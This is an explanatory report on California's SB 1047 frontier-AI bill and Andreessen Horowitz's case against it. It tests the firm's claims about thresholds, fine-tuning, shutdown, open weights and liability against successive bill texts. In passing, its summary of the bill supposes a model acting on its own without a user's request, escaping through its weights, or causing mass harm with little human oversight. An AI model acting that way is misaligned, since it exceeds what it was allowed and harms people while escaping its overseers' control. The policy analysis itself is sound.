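# Andreessen Horowitz's opposition to California's AI safety bill SB 1047

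## What would SB 1047 have required, and what did Andreessen and Horowitz have against it?

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on companies that train the largest AI models. Its full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm usually abbreviated a16z, was one of its most active opponents.

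Wiener told Lawfare, an outlet that covers law and national security, that the bill grew out of dinners and salons with people working on AI. They discussed the technology's promise but worried that too little was being done on safety and that everyone was relying on non-binding pledges from the AI labs. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 2 April, lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Industry associations opposed the bill from early on, but the Senate sent it to the Assembly by 32 votes to 1.

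Marc Andreessen, who co-created the first widely used web browser, founded a16z with Ben Horowitz. The firm invests in young companies, and in August 2024 it reported over $35 billion in committed capital (money its investors have pledged) and stakes in nearly 100 AI companies. A law that raised the cost of building AI, or discouraged the release of free models for startups to build on, would have directly affected those companies. Andreessen also had ties to one of the large incumbents, Meta, whose board he had joined when it was called Facebook.

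### Which models and which harms

The bill applied only to unusually large models, and it measured size by the amount of arithmetic used in training. In training, a computer adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output, until the model performs well on a large body of data. Each addition or multiplication is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defined a covered model as one whose training both took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. The 10^26 figure is a total, so a data centre performing 10^20 operations per second, the bill's minimum for a "computing cluster", would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach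 it.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data to change its behaviour, and it usually takes far less computing than training a model from scratch. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did that fine-tuning took on a developer's duties. Plain copies of a covered model, and copies with lesser changes, were called covered model derivatives.

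Much of the dispute concerned open-source models. The first version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined an open-source model as one that is freely available and that anyone may modify and redistribute. In the debate, the term meant a model whose trained weights anyone can download, run and fine-tune. A company cannot recall weights it has published, which is why the bill's shutdown clause and its treatment of other people's modifications drew so much criticism.

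The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them. Losses on the same scale counted if a model caused them while acting with little human oversight, and its conduct would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. The definition also covered other grave harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a larger software system to which the model had not materially contributed. It did not cover biased hiring tools or false statements about people, which are the main subjects of most AI bills.

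### What a developer had to do

Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft and tampering, including by attackers with the skill and money of a state. It would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which in the final text meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control. The developer would have had to consider whether a sudden stop would disrupt critical infrastructure.

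The company would also have had to write a safety and security protocol, on which most of its other duties depended. The protocol had to set out protections that would amount to reasonable care against critical harm, a procedure for testing the model and its derivatives, the conditions for ordering a full shutdown, and how the company could later amend the protocol. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it, and senior staff had to be responsible for compliance. The company then had to publish the protocol, with redactions only for public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information, and send the redacted copy to the state's Attorney General, who could demand the full one.

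After training a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. This assessment had to come before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The developer would also have had to keep records of its tests detailed enough for a third party to repeat them, and take reasonable care to install safeguards and ensure that people could trace the model's actions back to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release or use the model. No official had to approve a release, so the developer would have made that judgement itself in the first instance, but it would have had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days of first using or releasing the model.

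Every year the developer would have had to review its protocol and safeguards and file a new statement, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The signatory would have had to describe the critical harms the model might cause and assess the risk that the protocol would not be enough to prevent them. From 1 January 2026, an independent auditor would have examined the developer's compliance annually, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

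Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General, starting when they learned of the incident or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. Incidents could include theft or escape of the model's weights, a critical failure of the company's controls, unauthorised use of the model to cause critical harm, or a model acting on its own without a user's request. These events would have counted only if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so an ordinary malfunction would not have had to be reported.

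The bill would have let the Attorney General sue over violations, with the heaviest penalties based on the cost of training. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing to train a covered model. The bill would also have protected employees from retaliation for reporting dangers to the state. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations and guidance under the act, including yearly updates to the operation thresholds. If a later budget funded it, the state would also have planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power.

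*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill as it stood in June, called the requirements "not onerous". The committee's staff reasoned that the risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that the developers already claimed to follow. That is a fair point about the largest labs, but the committee was rewriting the bill at the time and praised the result, and staff conceded that the details still needed work.

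### How the text changed

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047 in seven months, so a complaint that was accurate in May could be wrong by September. The early versions, unlike the final one, required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability. A developer that could certify this was exempt from most of the other duties.

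| Text of 2024 | Main change |
|---|---|
| 7 February | First version: covers models above 10^26 operations or of similar performance, and creates a state agency, the Frontier Model Division |
| 20 March | Changes "Systems" to "Models" in the title and rewrites the definition of an AI model |
| 8 April | First text after Wiener agreed to strike the words "in 2024" from the 10^26 threshold |
| 16 April | Renames the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption" |
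| 30 April and 16 May | Keep both the "similar performance" test and the "reasonably exclude" standard |
| 5 June | Adds the $100 million test, drops "similar performance", and asks for "reasonable assurance" of safety |
| 20 June | Abolishes the limited duty exemption, sets the 3 × 10^25 threshold for fine-tuning, and puts a board above the Frontier Model Division |
| 3 July | Narrows the definition of critical harm and requires yearly outside audits from 2028 |
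| 19 and 22 August | Replace "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", remove the Frontier Model Division and certification under penalty of perjury, and add the $10 million test for fine-tuning |
| 3 September | Final text, with minor changes of wording |

Most of these changes favoured developers. The California Legislature's 5 June text exempted smaller models. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported complaints from some supporters of AI regulation that covering only the largest and richest projects watered down the bill's original purpose. The August amendments went further in the same direction. Wiener's side presented them in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as the product of talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. TechRepublic headlined its article *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments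 from Anthropic*.

But some terms also became stricter in August. Under the July version of the bill, outside audits would have started in 2028 and developers would have sent their protocols to the Frontier Model Division. The final version moved the first audits up to 2026 and would have required developers to publish the protocols.

### What the founders argued on their own show

Andreessen and Horowitz have a podcast, The Ben & Marc Show. Four episodes from 2024 are relevant to AI regulation, dated 2 April, 16 July, 5 November and 12 November. SB 1047 does not appear in the published description of any of them, or in the list of timed chapters for the July episode. Either man may still have mentioned the bill, since the descriptions are short summaries of long conversations.

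The dates of the podcast episodes also support this. The April episode came out on the day of the Senate Judiciary hearing. The firm's episode list, a16z's *The Ben & Marc Show Podcast*, shows nothing between 16 July and 22 October 2024, the period of the August amendments, the final votes and the veto. When the founders returned, they first discussed an AI bot that had become a cryptocurrency millionaire.

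Andreessen and Horowitz were focused on federal policy. In July, in *Trump Vs. Biden*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) compared the two presidential candidates' policies for startups and announced which one they would support. The chapter list from The Ben & Marc Show (2024) shows that about twenty minutes of a ninety-minute conversation were about AI, starting just before minute 39. Nearly eleven of those minutes were about President Biden's executive order on AI, under the heading "Discussion on Executive Order limiting math operations in AI", and three were about AI regulation in general.

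The founders have kept up the argument in that heading. In *Ben Horowitz*, a February 2026 episode of the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis's podcast, Horowitz, Diamandis and colleagues (2026) discussed an exchange in which Horowitz had told a Biden official that regulating AI means regulating math. The argument is that training consists of additions and multiplications, so a rule that counts operations regulates arithmetic, which is no more the government's business than algebra is. Biden's October 2023 order used the same figure of 10^26 operations as SB 1047, so the objection also applies to the bill. It is weak in both cases. The order required companies to report on training runs above the figure but did not forbid them. In SB 1047 the count determined who owed the duties, and as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out, the bill banned no model for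 exceeding it. A more serious argument, which does not depend on calling AI mathematics, is that computing power is a poor stand-in for danger.

The other main theme is "Little Tech", the founders' name for startups as opposed to the largest technology companies. They set out their politics in an article, "The Little Tech Agenda", and devoted the July episode to it, covering cryptocurrency and the taxation of startups as well as AI. They had raised the theme before it had that name. In April, in *Politics & the Future of Tech with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) discussed why the political interests of "Big Tech" conflict with a good technological future.

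A speaker on a16z's separate policy podcast, in *catching up on the current moment*, argued that the harm comes about when large companies help shape rules that require every developer to get a regulator's approval, leaving new startups no way to compete. Economists call this regulatory capture, and it does happen. Whether SB 1047 was an example depends on how many startups the bill would have affected.

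The founders' own dealings with Big Tech were less hostile. The Ben & Marc Show's November episode, *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks*, followed a joint statement on AI policy that a16z had issued with Microsoft's two most senior figures, Satya Nadella and Brad Smith. The published notes mention finding "common ground", the difficulty of regulating powerful companies while leaving startups free, and a dispute over censorship within the AI safety community. In a post-election interview, The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, Andreessen called censorship by AI "a million times more dangerous" than censorship on social media. He attributed his support for Trump to the Biden administration's "seething contempt" for the technology industry.

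The descriptions contain less about open source. The April one lists a discussion of "the necessity of decentralized AI", which suggests AI that no small group of companies controls. Freely downloadable models are the obvious way to achieve that, but the description does not mention them or a state law that might discourage their release.

The descriptions of the founders' episodes contain even less about another principle in the firm's case against SB 1047, that government should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models alone. The bill clearly conflicted with that principle because its first duties fell due before training began. The closest match is the description of *Trump is About to Change Everything For Tech Startups*, the post-election conversation of 12 November in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) talked about "the rightful role of regulation". The phrase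 implies that they accept some regulation, but it doesn't show where they would draw the line.

Other people at a16z made the detailed case against SB 1047. Anjney Midha and Martin Casado, partners who invest in AI, and Jaikumar Ramaswamy, the chief legal officer, described what they thought the bill would do to startups, open-source developers and anyone whose model was misused by someone else.

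## Would the bill have covered startups and open-source developers?

SB 1047 could have covered a startup that trained a very large model itself or fine-tuned someone else's on a large scale. Even a startup with no duties under the bill could have been harmed if the bill had led big companies to stop publishing the models that startups build on. People at a16z made all of these arguments between June and August 2024, while the legislature was still amending the bill.

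### The size thresholds

In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview the firm published on 19 June, Midha (2024) objected to tying the rules to a fixed number of operations. He argued that because algorithms improve and computing gets cheaper, models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations would soon match the abilities of a 10^26 model of 2024. The threshold, he said, would then "quickly expand" to models well below the tech giants' largest.

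That was a good objection to the bill as it stood in the spring. The 16 April text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or enough computing that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with that many operations in 2024. Because the performance level stayed fixed at 2024, every gain in efficiency would have let a smaller and cheaper model reach it. A few years later, the bill could have covered a startup's model that nobody still considered advanced.

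But on 5 June, two weeks before the interview appeared, the California Legislature removed the performance test and added the $100 million cost test. Wiener relied on that change when he answered a16z and the startup investor Y Combinator on 1 July. Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that a newly trained model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million to be covered, so the bill would reach only large labs.

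The two tests together reverse Midha's conclusion. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin'* (2024), a training run of 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million at the time. That gives a price for computing:

$100,000,000 ÷ 10^26 operations = $1 per 10^18 operations

If the price of computing halves, the same run costs $50 million and the bill no longer covers the model. A developer then has to use more than 2 × 10^26 operations to exceed $100 million, so the effective computing threshold doubles. If the price falls tenfold, the threshold rises to 10^27 operations. Better algorithms can also take models out of the bill's scope. If a new method gives the abilities of a 10^26-operation model for a tenth of the computing, the developer uses 10^25 operations, spends about $10 million at 2024 prices and falls below both thresholds.

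The thresholds had a real flaw for people who wanted strict rules, because they could have left some dangerous models uncovered. The California Assembly's privacy committee acknowledged this in its June analysis. Its staff thought a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause critical harm, and that if 10^26 models became both dangerous and cheaper than $100 million, the legislature might have to pass another law to cover them. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the threshold for operations, but not the $100 million threshold.

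Midha thought the dollar test had the same flaws as the operation count, partly because nobody had defined the cost of training. He asked whether it included salaries, data, earlier training runs and the human feedback used to improve a model's behaviour. The California Legislature's 5 June wording counted only the cost of computing power, which excluded salaries and data purchases, but it was less clear about earlier runs. A company planning a $95 million run would therefore have needed legal advice that one planning a $5 million run would not.

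The firm's better argument was about budgets. In its letter to Wiener of 2 August, signed by Ramaswamy, a16z (2024) said that even early-stage AI startups "routinely" had training costs above $100 million. As evidence, it said that many startups, including several in its portfolio, had raised well over $100 million from investors to pay for training. But the money a startup raises is a poor measure of what it spends on computing for a single model, which is what the bill counted. A startup with $150 million also pays staff and runs experiments, and it may train several models.

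Budgets were growing fast, though. a16z cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. Its letter also cited Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost, as a reason the bill would soon cover many startups. But Moore's law makes each training run cheaper, so under the cost test it would slow the bill's spread to startups. If the price of an operation halves every two years, it falls by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and 4.1-fold annual growth in computing requires spending to grow about 2.9-fold a year.

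At that rate, a startup that spent $10 million on its largest run in mid-2024 would spend about $84 million in mid-2026 and pass $100 million a few months later, having already passed 10^26 operations. A startup that began at $1 million would need more than four years to reach $100 million. These figures assume that the startup keeps pace with the general trend, which would require investors willing to nearly triple its computing budget every year. Some of a16z's companies may well have had such investors. Most young companies that use AI do not train models on this scale, and in August 2024 the law firm Morgan Lewis judged the bill "less likely to impact AI startups, at least in the near term" in *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers*.

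Much of the disagreement was about what "startup" meant. Wiener used the word for companies that could not afford a $100 million training run, so the bill spared them almost by definition. a16z used it for young companies backed by venture capital, a few of which could spend as much as a large company. The figures in the letter don't show how many of these companies would have reached the bill's threshold, because they stop in mid-2024. They also count all models trained with over 10^23 operations (fewer than 10 in 2021 and more than 40 in 2023), which is a thousandth of the threshold, or about $100,000 of computing at the price above.

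a16z made a plainer mistake when it counted the existing models that the bill's definition would catch. It found at least three above 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. But 3 × 10^25 was the threshold for fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and the three companies had trained these models from scratch. The relevant figure was 10^26. Foley & Lardner put the largest known run, Gemini Ultra's, at 5 × 10^25 and found that the bill covered no existing model, although they expected one to pass 10^26 within a year.

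The firm's comparisons with older computers had a different problem. Midha's interviewer introduced the threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", which would make it a measure of speed. Midha correctly described it as the number of operations used in training. The interviewer then said that the Macintosh G4, a home computer of the 1990s, had enough computing power to count as a national security threat under the bill's parameters, and Midha called this "a great historical example". The August letter was more careful. It recalled export controls from the 1990s that limited sales of supercomputers by their speed, and noted that an iPhone 14, at 15.8 trillion operations a second, would now fall under them. To reach the bill's total, that phone would need

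10^26 ÷ (1.58 × 10^13 per second) ≈ 6.3 × 10^12 seconds, or about 200,000 years.

The letter argued that fixed technical limits go out of date, not that the bill covered phones. Limits on speed or operations alone do go out of date, but adding a price test avoids this problem. If the export controls had applied only to computers costing more than $10 million, they would never have covered a phone.

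### Fine-tuning someone else's model

a16z had firmer ground when it turned to fine-tuning. Wiener had written that only models costing over $100 million to train were covered, and the letter pointed out that the July text had no cost test for fine-tuned models. At $1 per 10^18 operations, reaching the fine-tuning threshold cost about $30 million. A company could therefore have taken on a developer's duties for less than a third of the sum Wiener kept repeating. Elsewhere in his reply he did mention that very large fine-tuning runs counted as well.

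The letter went on to note that the definition of a covered model derivative had no minimum size, and concluded that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. This conclusion confuses the models the bill described with the people who had duties under it. Under the definition a California Assembly committee wrote in June, a developer was someone who initially trained a covered model, or who fine-tuned one with enough computing power to cross the threshold. Someone who made a smaller change produced a derivative but did not become a developer. The derivative category existed mainly to make the original developer consider what might happen to copies of its model.

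Suppose a startup downloads a covered model and spends $1 million fine-tuning it to answer questions about tax law. At mid-2024 prices, that buys 10^24 operations, one thirtieth of the threshold. Under the July text, the startup has made a derivative and does not have to write a safety protocol, undergo an audit or report to the state. The same is true under the final text, both because the startup used too few operations and because it spent less than $10 million.

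The two texts would have had different effects later on. If computing became thirty times cheaper, $1 million would buy 3 × 10^25 operations, and under the July text the startup would become a developer. It could also have become one without any fall in prices, because from 2027 the Frontier Model Division could have set a new fine-tuning threshold, and no minimum cost would have limited how low it went. The committee's text directed the agency to aim at the models that posed the greatest risk, so a very low figure would have been hard to defend. Even so, a16z's complaint that the agency had too much discretion was reasonable here, more so than for newly trained models, which the $100 million test protected.

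The $10 million minimum added in August removed this risk, and according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, no government agency could change that figure. The amendments also addressed a concern specific to open models, which several people may fine-tune in turn. Each person would count only their own fine-tuning toward the minimum, so work that others did before a startup downloaded the weights could not put the startup over it.

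In a careless piece of drafting, the California Legislature's final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), also put the $10 million phrase in the definition of a derivative. Under a literal reading, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, so the tax startup's version would have fallen into no category. This would not have hurt the startup, but a court would have had to decide whether the original developer had to take such copies into account.

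### The shutdown rule

The requirement that a developer be able to carry out a full shutdown alarmed open-source developers from the start. *California Senator Scott Wiener Introduced New Bill* (2024), a client alert from the law firm Benesch the week after the bill's introduction, had "Kill Switch" in its headline. The definition of "full shutdown" then changed several times.

| Text of 2024 | What a full shutdown had to stop |
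|---|---|
| 16 April | The covered model with all copies and derivatives, on all computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person" |
| 5 June | The same, but on computers held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster, with an exception for models under standard public licences |
| July | Training; a covered model; all derivatives "controlled by a developer" |
| Final | Training; a covered model "controlled by a developer"; all derivatives "controlled by a developer" |

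In his July reply, Wiener wrote that "we believe the bill has never required" the original developer to be able to shut down derivatives outside its control. The April wording does not support that. The bill defined a person as any individual, company or other nongovernmental group, so "a person" could mean a stranger who had downloaded the weights. A developer cannot switch off a stranger's computer, so on this reading it could not have lawfully published a covered model without first qualifying for an exemption. "A person" could also mean the developer who owed the duty. That reading makes better sense of the sentence, since every computer is in somebody's possession and the phrase would otherwise exclude almost nothing. Wiener may well have intended it, but a company deciding whether to release its weights could not have been sure that a court would agree.

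A critic quoted in THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) objected that a developer no longer controls a model once a third party has downloaded it, and that the bill did not explain how a shutdown could then work. The article appeared in August, but the objection fits the spring version of the bill and refers to the "similar performance" test that legislators had removed in June.

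The June exception was meant to answer such complaints, MultiState reported. It excluded models obtained under a licence that the owner did not grant "on a discretionary basis" or negotiate separately, which describes an ordinary open-source licence. The California Chamber of Commerce found the exception too hard to interpret. The Assembly committee then replaced it with the three-part definition still in the bill in July. According to the California Legislature's analysis, a developer could now build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran the model, and downloaded models would not contain a kill switch.

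a16z was not satisfied. Its letter argued that the words "controlled by a developer" limited only the derivatives, so that a developer still had to be able to shut down covered models outside its control. The letter quoted the grammar correctly, and a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory sets out the definition in the same way. But the gap was smaller than it looked. The bill's definition of a derivative began with "an unmodified copy of a covered model". Every copy that someone downloaded was therefore a derivative, and the limit applied to it. What remained under the heading of "a covered model" was mainly the original on the developer's own machines. The final text added the missing words anyway, which closed the gap that the letter had identified.

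The rule required developers to have the shutdown capability before training began. In its letter, a16z objected that they could not know in advance whether a model would be covered, so in practice every model would need a kill switch. It is hard to believe that a developer could not predict this for a $100 million training run, because it would have to plan and pay for that much computing beforehand, and the bill measured cost by prices at the start of training. The firm also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch as they exploit backdoors in encryption. That would be a serious danger if the switch were code inside the model's weights, but a developer could comply by being able to stop its own servers.

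The July text let a court order a full shutdown of a covered model, and the letter pointed out that businesses relying on the model might suddenly lose it. This was a risk for startups that rented access over the internet, but a startup that had downloaded the weights could have kept running its copy. In August the drafters removed shutdown and deletion from the listed remedies, though a court could still have issued an injunction if the ordinary legal conditions for one were met.

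### Whether companies would still publish their weights

Even a perfectly drafted shutdown rule would not have answered the objection of Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team. Like Andreessen Horowitz, Ng wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves, because the builder of a general-purpose model cannot guarantee what other people will do with it. Duties placed on the model would therefore fall most heavily on developers who give their models away.

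The bill's testing rules would have required developers to consider later modifications of a model, including the removal of safeguards. A company that keeps a model's weights private can monitor how customers use it, block an account or fix a weakness after release, but once the company publishes the weights, it can do none of these things to the copies. Publishing the weights would therefore have made it harder to show that the model's remaining risk was acceptable, and a company's lawyers might have advised keeping them private.

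Under SB 1047, the original developer remained responsible for a model's safety until somebody else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the computation needed to train the smallest covered model. Yet a model's behaviour can change after very little fine-tuning. The California Legislature's committee staff cited leaked figures, which they warned might be unreliable, that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). OpenAI suggested in its guidance that fine-tuning starts to have an effect at about 200,000 tokens, 65 million times fewer. The staff wrote that "it is not clear" a developer could guarantee safety across that range. Their remedy was to let the state update the threshold from 2027, which would have been little help to a company deciding on a release before then.

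Wiener answered that he strongly supported open source and had amended the bill to protect it. He cited a new advisory council on open-source AI and a seat for the open-source community on the board overseeing the Frontier Model Division. a16z replied that none of this relaxed any duty, and that guidelines written only for open models could only add to the burden. The first claim was true of the July text, because a board seat gives the community influence over future rules but doesn't help developers comply with the current ones. The second was more speculative, because guidance can also show developers an accepted way to comply. The August amendments helped open-source developers more by changing the standard to reasonable care and narrowing their responsibility for harm done with modified copies.

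Few companies would have faced the decision. Nobody had published a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and anyone who did so under the bill would have spent over $100 million on it. But a few publishers can supply many startups. Midha named Mistral, a French AI company, and Facebook as examples of companies whose published weights let startups build on their investment. Facebook's parent, Meta, was also close to the 10^26 threshold. Its Llama 3.1 405B had used more than 3 × 10^25 operations, and a successor a year later that followed the trend of 4.1-fold yearly growth would have used over 1.2 × 10^26.

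If such a successor had posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, the bill would have served its purpose by keeping its weights private. The harm to startups would have come from losing access to models that were probably safe but whose developers could not show this with enough confidence to publish them. Neither a16z nor Wiener estimated how many such models there would be.

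## Would developers have been punished for what others did with their models?

In the June interview, Midha said that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for the hazardous purposes the bill listed, that they would be held responsible for any misuse by people who had modified the models, and that founders would risk jail. The bill covered proof of safety, false statements and lawsuits in separate clauses, and legislators rewrote all of them over the summer.

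### How sure a developer had to be

In the spring, the bill exempted a developer from most of its duties only if the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. This was difficult under the California Legislature's 8 April text, because the developer had to allow a margin for safety and count capabilities that would emerge only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring them out. It also had to make a first decision before training, when there was no model to test. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22", because a company could not test a model without training it and, the Chamber said, could not train it before deciding. The second claim was wrong, because a developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability could still train the model if it first took the bill's precautions and no unreasonable risk remained.

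On 5 June the California Legislature replaced those words with "reasonable assurance" that the model lacked hazardous capabilities, and added that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". LegiScan lists no other version until 20 June, so this text was current when a16z published the interview on 19 June. It had probably also been published when Midha spoke, because he and his interviewer discussed the $100 million test, which first appeared in it. His description was therefore wrong when a16z published it, and it would have been an exaggeration even in April. The mistake is partly excusable, because the June text also required developers to install reasonable safeguards to "prevent an individual from being able to use" a model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. A reader who missed the word "reasonable" could have read that as requiring perfect safeguards.

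The day before the interview appeared, Wiener told an Assembly committee that he accepted its amendments, including one that ended the exemption, according to CalMatters' transcript. The amended bill required every developer of a covered model to write a protocol giving reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

In his August letter for Andreessen Horowitz (2024), Ramaswamy no longer said that developers had to prove a negative, and made a better objection. He complained that the bill explained reasonable assurance only by what it did not mean, so companies had to guess how far short of certainty they could stop. Later that month legislators replaced the term with "reasonable care", the ordinary test in negligence law, which asks what a sensible person in the same position would have done. *Misrepresentations of California's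 AI safety bill* (2024), an article from the Washington think tank Brookings, judged that the change probably made the bill less rigorous but more predictable. Courts have hundreds of years of precedent on reasonable care and far less on reasonable assurance.

The California Legislature's final text gave courts four things to weigh in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety protocol
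- how faithfully it had followed the protocol
- how the protocol compared with those for similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks

In June, similar considerations had appeared only in jury instructions that a state agency was to propose. But the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk remained strict because it did not mention care. Read literally, it could have applied to a developer that had tested carefully and still missed a danger.

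### Prison

The most alarming claim came from Y Combinator, which wrote, in a passage that Wiener quoted, that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". a16z said more mildly that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability" on model developers.

Until August, a16z's statement was literally true. Developers had to file certifications under penalty of perjury, and according to the official summary of the bill's 5 June text, the bill expanded the scope of that crime. The introduction to the firm's interview correctly described the offence as misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the state. But Midha went further in the interview itself and came close to Y Combinator's claim. He objected to criminal liability "when downstream users do something bad", which the perjury clause did not create.

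Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, and that people run the same risk when they sign a tax return. A developer who made an honest mistake or a wrong prediction would not have committed perjury, even if the model later caused harm.

Andreessen Horowitz agreed that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct, but thought that what developers had to certify made the threat of prosecution more serious than Wiener suggested. A senior officer would have had to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms a model might reasonably cause, and to the risk that the company's own protocol would fail to prevent them. Nobody can estimate either precisely. Ramaswamy feared that an officer who left out a severe but unlikely harm might face prosecution.

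That fear overstated the danger. Brookings explained that a California prosecutor must show that the defendant called the information true while knowing it was false, and that prosecutors seldom bring such charges because intent is hard to prove. An officer who put a risk at 1 in 10,000 and believed it would not have lied, even if the disaster happened a week later. The clause existed to deter dishonesty, such as an officer giving that figure while concealing that the company's engineers had put the risk nearer 1 in 100. Brookings also reported a worry that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause.

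Ramaswamy argued more persuasively that lawyers would tell careful officers to list every conceivable risk, and that the state would learn little from the lists. He cited Joost Impink and colleagues, who found in 2021 that beyond a certain point, more financial disclosure is associated with worse decisions by analysts. He was less accurate in suggesting that developers would have to swear to a product's risks before selling it. The California Legislature's June rewrite set the first certification deadline at 30 days after release. Only developers claiming the abolished exemption had needed to certify anything before training.

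In August the legislature replaced the sworn certification with an unsworn "statement of compliance". The same officer had to sign it and its contents were nearly the same, but anyone who lied in it would have faced California's ordinary civil liability for submitting false documents to the government. Brookings expected little practical difference because perjury convictions are rare. But the change mattered a great deal to the public argument, because nobody had a basis for warning founders about prison under the final bill.

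### Lawsuits and fines

Only the Attorney General could have gone to court under the bill, apart from employees seeking protection against retaliation. For a first violation, the fine could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. The smallest training run the bill covered for a new model was $100 million, for which the maximum fines would have been $10 million and then $30 million. For a $1 billion run, they would have been $100 million and $300 million. Before June, the bill had applied these percentages to all the costs of developing the model except labour, which could have included the cost of buying data.

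Under the California Legislature's final text, the Attorney General could have sought both fines and damages, including punitive damages, with no stated maximum on the damages. A company could not have avoided paying by putting the model in a subsidiary set up for that purpose.

Wiener argued that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, already exposed startups and other developers to more legal risk than his bill would. Under tort law, anyone injured by a model can sue its developer, whatever the model's size. He said his bill was much narrower.

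Andreessen Horowitz answered that tort law exposes software companies to less liability than Wiener implied. Most users agree to a contract with the developer, and California courts generally do not let a party to a contract sue in negligence over purely financial losses. That rule applies to a business customer whose software fails, but it has little to do with critical harm, because most victims would be strangers who had never signed a contract, and many would be dead or injured. The final text also voided any contract term that tried to waive liability under the bill or pass it on to customers.

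Ramaswamy was right, though, that the bill added obligations tort law does not impose. A negligent company normally owes nothing until somebody suffers harm, and even the strict rules on defective products apply only once a company sells or distributes the product. SB 1047 would have required a written protocol, annual reviews and outside audits whether or not anything went wrong. Ramaswamy pointed out that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety to apply, and that competitors might use public records requests to obtain confidential material companies sent to the state. The final text exempted protocols and audit reports from such requests, but audits would still have begun in 2026 even if there were no agreed measures by then.

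Wiener also overstated his reassurance when he wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The California Legislature's 5 June text allowed injunctions and orders to delete a model only in response to harm, theft or an imminent threat to public safety, but it attached no such condition to fines. A developer that skipped a required review could have been fined up to $10 million on a $100 million model even if nobody had been hurt. Legislators amended the bill again on 20 June, before Wiener wrote, but the California Legislature's committee analysis of those amendments still tied only the other remedies to harm or imminent danger. According to Brookings, the July text also let the Attorney General sue over negligent safety practices before any harm, and this changed only with the August amendments.

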